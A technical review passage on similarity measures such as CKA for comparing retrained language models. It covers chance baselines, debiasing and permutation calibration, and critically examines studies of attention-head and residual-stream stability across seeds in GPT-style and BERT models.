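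| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Matching questions to answers (probe) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | Film reviews (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted directions | Film reviews (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
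| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

CKA led narrowly when the layer varied, and came last when the researchers deleted directions or changed the fine-tuning seed. Procrustes was never far behind the best measure. The last two rows, which matter most for refits, cover 100 smaller BERT models from ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. None of the measures was much help in predicting which of these models would do well on unusual inputs. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these two benchmarks for a clear result. Even so, a high score between refits is weak evidence that they will behave alike on data other than those used to compare them.

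### Moving the score without changing the function

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found that it was often easy to modify a model's representation to raise or lower its CKA with another representation without changing the model's functional behaviour. Murphy and colleagues summarise the result as a sensitivity to subset translation, which means shifting the vectors of some inputs together and leaving the rest in place.

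Moving the vector for a single input can sharply lower CKA. Suppose a representation spreads 1,000 inputs evenly over ten directions, and a copy differs only in that one input's vector is shifted along an eleventh direction that no other input uses. A shift of 23 times the typical vector length lowers CKA between the copy and the original from 1 to 0.5, and a shift of 100 times that length lowers it to below 0.04. Yet a later layer that doesn't read from the eleventh direction computes exactly what it did before, provided there is no normalisation step in between.

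Noise can also lower the CKA between networks that share a solution. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) wanted to train networks to solve a task in a new way by penalising similarity to a network that had already solved it. They rejected CKA as the penalty because a network could lower it by keeping the old solution and adding irrelevant activity in other directions. They show that if two networks share the same k underlying variables and one also carries very strong noise, CKA over P inputs falls to at most the order of √(k/P), which is about 0.03 for ten variables and 10,000 inputs.

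Noise need not be strong to lower CKA if it occupies many directions. Suppose two models share ten directions of equal variance, and one model has another hundred directions of the same variance that are unrelated to anything in the other. With unlimited data, CKA is √(10/110), or 0.30. Qian and Pehlevan instead used linear regression from the noisy network to the clean one, which still gives a perfect score because everything in the clean network is recoverable from the noisy one. A low CKA therefore doesn't show that two models lack common content, which matters for any claim that attention heads differ more than the residual stream does.

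Constructed examples like these show what can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. In practice, very large activations and too few inputs are more common problems.

### The score of two unrelated models

Two representations with nothing in common can have a high CKA if the number of inputs is small compared with the width. The cause is the diagonal of the Gram matrices, where each input is compared with itself. Suppose each model has width d, and each of n inputs has coordinates that are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. A diagonal entry is the squared length of one vector, which is close to d in both models. An off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two unrelated vectors, so it averages 0 and its square averages d.

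When the two Gram matrices are multiplied entry by entry, the n diagonal products are each about d², while the products off the diagonal have random signs and largely cancel. In the norms, everything is squared and nothing cancels. So

⟨K, L⟩ ≈ nd²

‖K‖² ≈ ‖L‖² ≈ nd² + n²d

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

Centring barely changes this. For d = 512, unrelated representations score 0.84 with 100 inputs and 0.09 with 5,000. These figures and those in the table were calculated for idealised data, not measured on language models.

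| Width d | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 5,000 | n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,280 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

When two models differ in width, the chance baseline is the geometric mean of the values for the two widths. Murphy and colleagues give a 2008 formula that differs only in using n + 1 in place of n. They also tested the effect of width directly by comparing a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. The formula gives a chance score of 0.07 for the narrowest matrix and 0.71 for the widest.

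Real activations usually have a much lower baseline, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. If the sample has variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along its principal directions, one common definition of its effective dimension is

D = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

A representation's effective dimension, D, equals the number of directions when all the variances are equal, and approaches 1 when a single direction dominates. If one model's inputs are shuffled, the average linear CKA over all possible shufflings is exactly √(D_X D_Y) / (n − 1), where D_X and D_Y are the two models' effective dimensions and n is the number of inputs. A representation with one direction of variance 100 and a hundred of variance 1 has an effective dimension of only about 4, so two such models would score about 0.004 by chance on 1,000 inputs. Two models with 101 equal directions each would score about 0.10. Researchers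 therefore can't calculate the chance score from the models' widths alone and have to estimate it from the activations.

Too few inputs also inflate the score of models that do have something in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves this for two isotropic representations built partly from the same signal. With the number of inputs fixed, CKA tends to 1 as the width grows, however weak the shared signal is. For example, two representations whose CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited data have an expected score of about 0.88 at a width of 512 with 100 inputs, barely above the 0.84 that unrelated representations would get.

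### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonal causes the problem, the remedy is to remove it. Debiased CKA starts by setting every diagonal entry of both Gram matrices to zero. It then centres each matrix A with slightly altered divisors, which allow for the missing entries:

Ã_ij = A_ij − r_i/(n − 2) − c_j/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2)) for i ≠ j, and Ã_ii = 0

Here r_i is the sum of row i, c_j is the sum of column j, and t is the sum of all the entries. The score is the cosine between the two resulting matrices, as before. Kornblith and colleagues adopted this correction in an updated version of their paper, using a 2007 estimator of HSIC. But Murphy and colleagues found that researchers kept publishing results with the uncorrected score.

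In their random-matrix test, debiased CKA correctly showed no similarity at any width. They then compared two image networks with recordings of human brain activity. The fMRI recordings covered 720 images, with about 1,000 measurements per image from the primary visual cortex. Ordinary CKA between the networks and the brain was only slightly higher when the images were correctly paired than when the pairing was scrambled. Debiased CKA was zero for the scrambled pairing and slightly positive for the correct one. With MEG, another recording method, ordinary CKA was the same for both pairings and debiased CKA showed no similarity. Without the scrambled control, the ordinary scores would have looked like evidence that the networks resemble the brain.

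Debiasing is also useful for large samples that don't fit in memory. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) computes CKA from small batches of inputs, using Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal. With the ordinary estimator, each batch would add small-sample bias, and averaging over batches would not remove it.

Debiased CKA scores can still be noisy if they are computed on too few inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) measured how many images were needed for stable scores between image models. Most versions of CKA were stable with 10,000 images, but the RBF version with a narrow bandwidth (σ = 0.2) needed 30,000 because it depends on fine detail around each input.

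### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. A researcher computes the score for the correctly paired inputs, then shuffles the rows of one model's matrix so that each input is paired with a random other input, and computes the score again. This leaves each model's own geometry as it was and destroys only the correspondence between the two. After, say, 200 shuffles, the researcher sorts all 201 scores, including the original, and takes the 191st as the threshold τ. An unrelated pair would exceed it at most 5% of the time. If s is the original score and the measure has a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

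s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

A perfect match still scores 1, and anything at or below the threshold scores 0. In the example above, a raw score of 0.88 against a baseline of 0.84 becomes 0.25, the value that unlimited data would give. In practice, the calibrated score would be slightly lower because the threshold is a little above the average baseline. The share of scores at least as high as the original gives a p-value, which cannot be smaller than 1/201 with 200 shuffles.

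The researchers tested calibrated CKA on random matrices with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions. The raw CKA of unrelated matrices approached 0.8 in the worst cases, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero and the false alarm rate stayed at or below 5%. The results were the same for random numbers from distributions with many extreme values. When the researchers added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. Calibrated CKA also closely matched debiased CKA, which suggests that both remove the same bias. Thresholds settled after about 50 shuffles, but calibrated scores took 100 to 200, so the researchers recommend at least 200.

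The same experiments show that other measures also have baselines. Procrustes similarity rises with width much as CKA does, and PWCCA approaches its maximum once there are more dimensions than inputs. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the expected chance score is exactly k/(n − 1) regardless of width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

Shuffling the inputs gives a valid baseline only if they would be interchangeable when the models are unrelated, and tokens usually aren't. Suppose two unrelated models each assign every word a random vector of width 512, and we compare these vectors before any layer has acted. A sample of 50,000 tokens made up of 500 equally common words gives the same CKA as a sample containing each word once, about 0.51, because the repeats add no new vectors. Shuffling the tokens freely gives a baseline of 0.005, so the calibrated score is still about 0.5.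 It is this high because both models give every occurrence of a word the same vector, which requires no training.

For grouped data like these, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that keep the groups intact. In this example, a researcher could reassign whole words, so that every occurrence of "dog" in one model is paired with an occurrence of some other word in the second. The baseline would then be the correct 0.51. This problem is less severe when the inputs are whole prompts, though prompts that share a topic or template also form groups.

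### Searching for the best pair of layers

When researchers report the highest score among all pairs of layers, deeper models can look more alike simply because they have more pairs, and the maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. Gröger and colleagues show that if individual scores vary around their chance average by about σ, the expected maximum over M pairs exceeds that average by at most a constant times σ√(log M). This bound holds even when the pairs aren't independent, although the correlation between neighbouring layers reduces the effective number of comparisons.

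One test used pairs of artificial models with between 2 and 128 layers of random numbers. The highest raw CKA between layers of the two models rose with the number of layers. Calibrating every layer pair separately and then taking the maximum did not solve the problem, because with a 5% threshold about 7 of 144 unrelated pairs would pass by chance, and the maximum would be one of them. The correct procedure is to repeat the whole search on shuffled data. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same reordering to all layers of one model, recomputes CKA for every layer pair and keeps the highest value. The researcher then compares the actual maximum with these shuffled maxima. With this change, the calibrated scores no longer depended on the number of layers.

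Searching over layer pairs for the highest CKA inflates the score by an amount that depends on the data. For linear CKA on independent isotropic inputs, chance scores vary by only about 1/(n + d), so with 1,000 inputs even a search over thousands of pairs adds little compared with the bias from width. The search inflates scores more when layers differ in effective dimension, because it then favours the pairs with the highest chance baselines. Wider models are often also deeper, and Gröger and colleagues found that correcting for both width and depth removes most of the apparent rise of CKA with model size in comparisons of language and vision models. Comparing retrained models only at matching layers avoids the search.

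### Very large activations

Besides the outlier coordinates that Dettmers found, many transformers develop massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first token of a text, whatever it is. Linear CKA weights the largest directions so heavily that massive activations can determine nearly the whole score.

Suppose two unrelated models each have 100 directions of equal variance, and the sample consists of 100-token texts. In both models, let the first token of every text have an extra component 20 times as long as a typical vector, always in the same direction. Given enough texts, CKA between the models is 0.99, even though they share only a marker for the start of a text. If the researcher leaves out the first tokens, CKA falls to zero. The extra component can also lower CKA. Two models that are identical except that only one has this component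 would have a CKA of 0.03.

Debiasing does not correct this, because the agreement about first tokens is real. An ordinary shuffle does not correct it either, because scrambling the pairing removes that agreement. A shuffle that exchanges first tokens only with other first tokens does reveal the problem, since the shuffled scores remain at 0.99. Leaving out the first tokens is simpler, but massive activations can occur at other tokens, so it helps to check which tokens have unusually long vectors. Scaling every vector to unit length reduces the score of the two unrelated models to 0.01 without removing any tokens.

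Large coordinates that vary across all tokens need a different treatment. One option is to remove the largest principal direction from both models and compute CKA again. Another is to report a measure that gives large directions less weight, such as Procrustes similarity. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation also limits the outliers, but the score then changes when a model's representation is rotated. None of these is right for every purpose, and the large activations may matter to how the model works, so it is safest to report the score both with and without them.

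### What a CKA comparison should report

Readers can judge a CKA score between two models only if the study gives:

- the number of inputs, whether they are tokens or whole prompts, how many separate texts they come from, and the width and effective dimension of each representation;
- the exact site in the layer, and any scaling of vectors or removal of tokens;
- the kernel, and whether the estimator is the ordinary or the debiased one;
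- the scores after shuffling, with the number of shuffles and any groups that the shuffling kept together;
- how the researchers paired the layers, and, if they searched for the best pair, the result of the same search on shuffled data;
- the share of variance in the largest direction, and the score without that direction;
- a second measure with a different weighting, such as Procrustes similarity or nearest-neighbour overlap;
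- reference scores from the same inputs, such as those between different layers of one model and between untrained copies with different seeds.

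## A retraining experiment on GPT-style models

The finding that the residual stream matches better than the attention heads comes from a study of 1,210 small language models. Bali and colleagues, at McGill University and the Montreal AI research institute Mila, released it in February 2026, and it appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML that year. Most of the study concerns the heads. The residual stream measurement is a short addition at the end, described in much less detail.

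Bali and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had compared attention heads across seeds in GPT-type models, which predict each token from the tokens before it. Two papers from 2025 qualify this claim. Trott tracked heads that attend to the previous token across seeds of the Pythia models, and *Start Making Sense(s)* followed heads that may help a model interpret ambiguous words, using nine seeds of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model at 154 points in training. But both studied heads with a particular function, whereas Bali and colleagues scored every head without choosing a task.

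### The models

The study covers 26 configurations. Some models have no MLP sublayers, following work by Elhage and others on attention-only transformers. Half of the configurations use Adam and half use AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights slightly towards zero at every step (weight decay).

| | Smaller models | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2, 4 or 8 | 12 |
| Heads per layer | 8 or 16 | 12 |
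| MLP sublayers | With or without | With |
| Width of the residual stream | 512 | 768 |
| Training text | 2 billion tokens of C4 (web pages) | 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText (web pages) |
| Configurations | 24 | 2 |
| Refits of each | 50 | 5 |

Models with the same configuration differ only in their random seed. Comparisons between configurations are harder to interpret because more than one thing can change. GPT-2 small differs from the 8-layer models in width, tokenizer and training data as well as depth, so a difference between them may not be due to depth. The published template also gives every head 64 dimensions, however many heads a layer has. If the researchers used it as printed, a 16-head layer has twice as many attention weights as an 8-head layer.

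Bali and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test training settings exhaustively and that their budget limited the model sizes and variants they could train. Their largest model, at 124 million parameters, is far smaller than those now in commercial use.

### How they score a head

To score the heads of one refit, which they call the anchor, the researchers run it and all the other refits on the same 100 prompts. ChatGPT wrote the prompts. They are unfinished openings of stories, dialogues, recipes, letters and pieces of code, with a requested length of 15 to 80 tokens. The calculation for one head of the anchor has four steps:

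1. For each prompt, take the head's attention pattern and the pattern of one head in the same layer of another refit. Flatten each table into a single long vector and compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.
2. Average this cosine over the 100 prompts.
3. Do the same for every head in that layer of the other refit, and keep the highest average.
4. Average these highest values over all the other refits.

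If A is the pattern of head i in anchor m, B is the pattern of head j in refit n, and there are N refits and a set P of prompts, the head's stability is

S_i = 1/(N − 1) Σ_{n≠m} max_j (1/|P|) Σ_p cos(A_i(p), B_j(p))

A layer's stability is the mean stability of its heads. Reordering the heads or rotating the residual stream does not change the score.

Each head in the anchor is matched independently to the most similar head in the refit, so several heads can share the same match. Suppose all eight heads in a layer of the anchor attend to the first token, but only one of the eight in the same layer of a refit does. Every head in the anchor then has an excellent match, and the layer scores close to 1. If the two models swap roles, only one head is certain to have a good match. The score therefore shows whether each head has a counterpart, but not whether the heads correspond one to one. It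 also ignores what each head writes into the residual stream, because it compares only attention patterns.

### Middle layers match least well

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer and MLPs, trained with Adam, layer stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then recovered in the last layers. The paper gives only these two stability values in its text and plots the rest. Other configurations were also least stable in the middle layers. In the 8-layer and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was at a relative depth of roughly 0.4 to 0.8, and the choice of optimiser did not significantly affect its position. Heads within a layer sometimes had similar scores and sometimes varied widely.

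The difference between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models, most clearly at 8 and 12 layers. Deeper models have more layers to take the maximum and minimum over, so the difference would grow somewhat even if every layer's stability varied in the same way. The difference was also slightly larger with 8 heads per layer than with 16. This would be expected, because taking the best match from 16 candidates gives more chances of a good one.

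The researchers then let each head match a head in any layer of the other refit. Scores rose slightly because there were more candidates, and the dip remained. For most heads, the best match was still in the same layer or one close to it, though matches were more scattered among the middle layers. This is good evidence that the refits share some organisation by depth, because this version of the test did not favour matches within the same layer.

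Another analysis compared what heads output instead of where they attend. For each head, the researchers calculated the distances between its outputs on different prompts, and placed heads with similar tables of distances near one another on a two-dimensional map. Heads from all the configurations grouped by relative depth. As described, the method does not rescale the distances, so heads at similar depths might group together partly because their outputs are similar in size. The map also gives no score for how closely two heads agree.

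### The score of unrelated heads

A stability of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing the score that unrelated heads would get. Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine between two attention patterns can't be negative either and is usually well above zero. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of the pattern is the same for all heads.

Two heads that do different things can still have similar attention patterns, as an example with three tokens shows. Suppose one head attends mainly to the first token, with rows (1, 0, 0), (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and another always attends to the previous token, with rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The dot product of the flattened patterns is 1 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 2 and their squared lengths are 2.48 and 3, so their cosine similarity is 2/√7.44, or about 0.73. This is slightly higher than the average for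 layer 5.

The baseline falls in longer prompts, but attention sinks, which are common, can keep it high. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, describe these sinks, in which the first token receives the most attention although it carries little meaning. If two heads each give 70% of their attention to the first token and 30% to one other token, always a different one for each head, their cosine over a long prompt is about 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84, even though the first token is the only one they both attend to.

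Bali and colleagues report no chance baseline for the heads. Their closest measure is commonness, which is how much each head resembles the others in its own layer. It uses the same cosine and prompts, but within one model. Commonness was high in the early and late layers and low in the middle, much like stability. They present middle-layer heads as unusually distinct as well as unstable.

It may also explain part of the first result. If all the heads in a layer are nearly alike, a head in the anchor can match any of them, so a high score is weak evidence that a particular head recurs. The heads of layer 1, for example, could average 1.0 because they all attend in the same way in every refit. In a layer with diverse heads, a high score requires a specific counterpart. The dip in stability could therefore occur even if training reproduced specialised heads equally reliably at every depth.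 Researchers could separate these possibilities by reporting how far the best match's score exceeds the average candidate's.

Prompt length raises the same question. The researchers had a language model generate 20 prompts of 50 words, along with versions cut to 40, 30, 20, 10 and 5 words, and recalculated stability at each length. It fell sharply as the prompts grew longer, especially in the middle layers. They conclude that longer prompts leave more room for variation in how tokens interact, which reduces the agreement between seeds. But unrelated heads also agree less on longer prompts. If two heads each put all their attention on one randomly chosen token at every position, their expected cosine over T tokens is

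(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) / T

This is 0.46 for 5 tokens, 0.18 for 20 and 0.09 for 50. The same effect could explain some of the measured fall, but the study does not show how much.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces* (2026) measures how much the spaces spanned by different heads' weight matrices overlap in GPT-2 small, and compares the distribution of overlaps with the one that random spaces would produce. A baseline for attention patterns could compare a head's pattern on one prompt with the candidate head's pattern on a different prompt of the same length. This would keep similarity due to a general preference for certain positions and remove similarity due to the text. Repeating the search for the best match on these mismatched prompts would also account for the number of candidates.

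### Query weights and weight decay

The researchers looked for properties of a model that might explain why some layers are less stable, and found one in the query weights. To decide where to attend, a head multiplies the current token's vector by a query matrix and each available token's vector by a key matrix. The dot product of the two results, divided by a constant, is a score z_ij. The head turns the scores into attention weights with the softmax function:

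A_ij = exp(z_ij) / Σ_k exp(z_ik)

For each configuration, Bali and colleagues calculated the correlation across layers between stability and the average size (Frobenius norm) of the heads' query matrices. They describe it as clearly negative, meaning layers with larger query weights tend to be less stable. They list all 26 values, which the table summarises by depth. The last two columns, which are not from the paper, show the results of the usual two-sided 5% test on each correlation, calculated as if the layers were independent.

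| Layers | Configurations | Correlations | Size needed to pass | Number that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | Seven of −1 and one of +1 | No test possible | – |
| 4 | 8 | −0.96 to −0.22 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | −0.84 to −0.03 | 0.71 | 2 |
| 12 | 2 | −0.82 and −0.51 | 0.58 | 1 |

The 2-layer correlations look perfect because each is computed from only two points. A straight line always passes through two points, so the correlation must be +1 or −1 unless the values tie. These eight results show only which of the two layers had the larger query weights, and in one configuration it was the more stable layer.

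The other 18 correlations are all negative, which is unlikely to be chance even though few of them pass the test individually. However, they are not independent evidence. If query weights generally grow towards the middle of a network and stability generally falls there, every configuration will show a negative correlation, whether or not one causes the other. The size of the query matrix is also somewhat arbitrary, because doubling a head's query weights and biases and halving its key weights and biases leaves every attention weight unchanged.

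A link is still plausible, because larger query weights usually produce larger differences between scores, and the softmax then concentrates attention on fewer tokens. Concentrated patterns are less likely to overlap than diffuse ones. If the scores of two unrelated heads are independent random numbers with standard deviation σ, the cosine between their rows of attention weights is about exp(−σ²) for a token with many predecessors. With σ = 1 it is 0.37. Halving both heads' query weights halves σ and raises the cosine to 0.78, although each head still ranks the tokens in the same order. Layers with small query weights could therefore look stable because their heads attend diffusely.

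Bali and colleagues reasoned that if growing weights cause instability, weight decay should reduce it, so they trained a matching set of models with AdamW. Head stability rose clearly in all the attention-only models and in the 8-layer and 12-layer models with MLPs, but only a little in the 2-layer and 4-layer models with MLPs. AdamW also narrowed the gap between the most and least stable layers. Validation perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was nearly the same with either optimiser.

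The GPT-2 small runs differed in learning rate as well as optimiser. The published settings give 0.00005 for Adam and 0.0001 for AdamW, so the improvement could come from the learning rate, the weight decay or both. The smaller models all used a learning rate of 0.0001 and differed only in weight decay. The results for the 8-layer models are therefore better evidence that weight decay raises the score, and they are also based on 50 refits instead of 5.

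The AdamW models may score higher because they learn the same heads more often, or because weight decay makes attention more diffuse, which would make every pair of heads more alike, including pairs with different functions. The researchers confirmed that AdamW reduces the size of the heads' outputs, as they expected. But this check doesn't measure how concentrated the attention patterns are, so either explanation could be right. Comparing the AdamW models' scores with a baseline from mismatched heads or prompts would help decide between them.

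### Removing heads from the model

The instability of some heads would matter less if those heads contributed little to a model's predictions. To test whether this is so, Bali and colleagues ablated each head in the anchor separately, setting its output to zero and measuring the change in perplexity on the 100 prompts. Within each layer, they correlated this change with head stability. A negative correlation means that the less stable heads in that layer tend to be the more important ones.

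The correlations were small and somewhat noisy, but the overall trend was negative across layers. The researchers conclude that unstable heads matter more for performance in later layers than in earlier ones. In the paper's conclusion, they go further and suggest that the components most critical to performance may be the hardest to reproduce. In their lay summary for ICML, they claim only that unstable heads are relatively more important in some deeper layers.

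The evidence fits the careful version better. Each correlation is computed from the 8, 12 or 16 heads in one layer of a single refit. With eight heads, as with eight layers in the table above, a correlation must reach 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. The researchers describe their correlations as small. The 100 prompts contain at most about 8,000 tokens, which is little text for measuring small changes in perplexity.

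Zeroing a head's output is also an imperfect measure of its importance. Later layers often compensate for a missing head, so an important head can appear expendable. A head that always adds roughly the same vector may instead appear important because later layers were trained with that vector present. Replacing the head's output with its average would avoid the second problem but not the first.

These results show that some heads that matter don't recur when a model is retrained, but they don't establish that a model's most important heads are generally the least stable.

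### The residual-stream measurement

The refits behave similarly even though their heads differ, so Bali and colleagues suspected that the residual stream might be more stable than the heads that write into it. They ran the anchor and another refit on the 100 prompts and recorded the residual stream in each layer immediately after the attention sublayer added its update. They then computed CKA between the same layers of the two models. The residual stream was consistently more stable than the corresponding heads across configurations and optimisers, and changing the optimiser had no major effect on it.

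They used an RBF kernel with a "threshold" of 1.0, following the implementation of Kornblith and others. The threshold most likely sets the bandwidth σ as a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so a value of 1.0 would make σ equal to the median. This is wider than the bandwidths of 0.2 to 0.8 that Kornblith's team reported, and it should bring the results closer to those of linear CKA.

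The CKA results appear only as plotted curves, and the text gives no value for any layer of any model. The researchers computed CKA on activations "over the prompt set", but they do not say whether each prompt supplied one vector or one for every token, which matters a great deal for interpreting the curves. One vector per prompt would give 100 inputs, fewer than the width of the stream, while pooling all the tokens would probably give several thousand. They might also have computed CKA separately for each prompt and averaged the results. The paper mentions neither debiased CKA nor a comparison with shuffled inputs or untrained models.

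The chance score differs enormously between these possibilities. For n random inputs of width d, linear CKA has a chance score of about d/(n + d). An RBF kernel with σ equal to the median distance gives a slightly higher value, approximately

1 / (1 + 0.59 n/d)

The table shows the result for the two widths in the study, assuming an average prompt of 40 tokens. The numbers are calculated for idealised data, not measured on these models.

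| Inputs to CKA | n | Chance score, width 512 | Chance score, width 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tokens of one prompt, averaged over prompts | 40 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| One vector per prompt | 100 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| All tokens of all prompts | 4,000 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Real activations vary mainly along a few directions, which usually makes the chance score much lower. But chance scores like those in the table are possible, so a curve near 0.9 would mean little without a baseline or at least the number of inputs.

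Pooling the tokens would avoid most of this bias but could introduce another. The published configuration puts a start marker before each text by default, and the paper does not mention leaving it out. In a GPT-style model, nothing precedes the marker, so its vector is the same for every prompt. Suppose two otherwise unrelated models of width 512 both place the marker's vector very far from those of all other tokens, as often happens in transformers with massive activations. With 100 markers among 4,000 tokens, the RBF version of CKA is then about 0.90 instead of 0.18. Most of that score would come from the markers, which are 2.5% of the tokens, and would reflect only that both models represent the start of a text very differently from the rest.

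Bali and colleagues note that CKA ignores rotations and uniform scaling but not other transformations, so it can underestimate the similarity of refits that differ in other ways. In their introduction, they also cite work by Kornblith, Davari and others as showing that such comparisons can mislead. But for their own CKA result, they warn only about underestimation, while too few inputs or a shared start marker would make the stream look more similar than it is.

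### Two scores on different scales

The score for attention heads is the cosine similarity between attention patterns, while the score for the residual stream is the CKA between activations. Both scores equal 1 for a perfect match, but they have different chance baselines and measure different kinds of agreement. A higher score for the stream therefore does not by itself show that the stream is more stable than the heads.

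Correcting for a baseline could reverse the order of the scores. Suppose the heads in a layer score 0.70 and unrelated heads would score 0.30, while the stream scores 0.95 and unrelated streams would score 0.90. After permutation calibration, the heads would score about 0.57 and the stream 0.50. If the stream's baseline were 0.18 instead, the stream would score 0.94 after calibration and the original order would hold. The paper does not report the numbers needed to tell which case is closer to the truth.

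The researchers score each head by its best match among all the heads in a layer, but they compare the stream only with the stream in the same layer. Taking the maximum raises the heads' scores, yet the stream still scored higher, which supports their conclusion.

Calibration would remove the difference in baselines, but the scores still wouldn't be directly comparable. CKA may not detect differences in low-variance directions of the residual stream, while the cosine similarity between attention patterns changes with every shift of attention, in proportion to its size.

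Comparisons within one measure are safer. The dip in the middle layers is a difference between cosines, although their baseline may vary with depth. The difference between the optimisers is also informative, since AdamW raised the heads' scores in many configurations but left the stream's almost unchanged. But if the stream's CKA was already close to its maximum under Adam, it had little room to rise.

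A direct test would compute debiased linear CKA on the vector that each head writes, on the attention sublayer's combined update, and on the residual stream before and after that update, using the same tokens each time. Shuffled inputs would provide a baseline for each comparison, and a second measure such as Procrustes similarity would show whether the result depends on the highest-variance directions. Bali and colleagues have released their code and the weights of all their retrained models, so this test would require no new training.

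## Repeated training in other language models

Researchers have retrained several other kinds of language model and compared the copies, but rarely measured both the residual stream and the attention heads. A study of BERT that measured both reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Bali and colleagues. The hidden states (the vectors at the end of each layer) differed between seeds, mainly in the deep layers, while attention hardly differed.

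### BERT models aligned by an invertible network

*All Roads Lead to Rome* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares 25 BERT base models that differ only in their seed. The researchers averaged a layer's vectors over all tokens in each sentence to get one sentence vector, then trained a separate network to turn one model's sentence vectors into another's.

This separate network is invertible, so it can't discard information. Each of its steps leaves some coordinates of a vector alone and uses them to rescale and shift the rest:

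e′_rest = e_rest ⊙ exp(s(e_kept)) + t(e_kept)

Here s and t are learned functions, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Since e_kept passes through unchanged, anyone with the output can recompute s and t and undo the step exactly. The score is the Euclidean (L2) distance between the converted vectors and the second model's actual vectors, so 0 is a perfect match.

Ren and colleagues count two models as perfectly similar if some smooth invertible map connects their representations. This definition alone is very permissive, because such a map can carry any finite set of distinct points in 768 dimensions onto any other set of the same size. The useful evidence is how well a map works on sentences it wasn't trained on.

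The table gives their main results, which they measured on MNLI. Each example in this dataset is a pair of sentences, the first of which may or may not imply the second. Fine-tuning means further training on one task.

| | Distance before fine-tuning | Distance after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, layers 1–6 | About 0.02 | Little changed |
| Hidden states, layers 7–12 | 0.03 to over 0.06 | Up to 0.12 |
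| Attention weights, all layers | 0.0002 to 0.0004 | Mostly 0.0002 to 0.0004 |

The researchers conclude that the way hidden states interact is far more consistent across seeds than the hidden states themselves. But the distances for attention and for hidden states are in different units, and the paper describes no step that would make them comparable. Attention weights are small because each row of an attention pattern sums to one. The paper does not specify whether the published figures are mean squared differences per entry. If they are, two unrelated heads that each spread their attention evenly over a random half of 80 tokens would differ by 2/80², or about 0.0003, which is in the middle of the range that Ren and colleagues report for matching layers.

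The term "attention weights" is also unclear, since it could mean the attention patterns or the learned matrices that produce them. The matrices have the same problem of scale. BERT's matrices start as random numbers with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so two independent sets have a mean squared difference of less than 0.001. The hundredfold gap in mean squared difference between attention weights and hidden states could therefore come entirely from their different scales.

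The distances may not be comparable between alignment methods. Least-squares regression finds the linear map with the smallest squared error on its training data, but on the MNLI training sentences the paper reports a larger average distance for linear regression (0.100) than for the linear map derived from PWCCA (0.055). The researchers may have centred or scaled the data differently for the two methods.

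Comparing attention with itself before and after fine-tuning avoids the problem of units, and some of the contrast remains. Fine-tuning doubled the largest distance between deep hidden states but left attention about the same. However, fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so stable attention matrices would be unsurprising. The deep vectors may also spread further apart as each model learns to separate the answers, which would increase the distances even if the maps worked equally well in relative terms.

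Their most convincing experiment tests whether a model can use the converted vectors. For pairs of fine-tuned BERTs, the researchers converted the first model's last-layer vectors and substituted them for the second model's own vectors just before its classifier. Accuracy was 76% on MNLI, where guessing among three answers gives about 33%. It was 74% on film reviews and 86% on detecting paraphrases. With linear regression as the map, accuracy was 37%, 54% and 46%, close to guessing. This suggests that information in the last layers of retrained BERTs can be converted from one model to another, but only by a nonlinear map.

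The same experiment gives another reason to distrust the distances. An ordinary network that did not have to be invertible came closer to the target vectors on MNLI test sentences than the invertible one did (0.037 against 0.046). But the second model was only 30% accurate with the ordinary network's output inserted.

### How BERT could differ from GPT-style models

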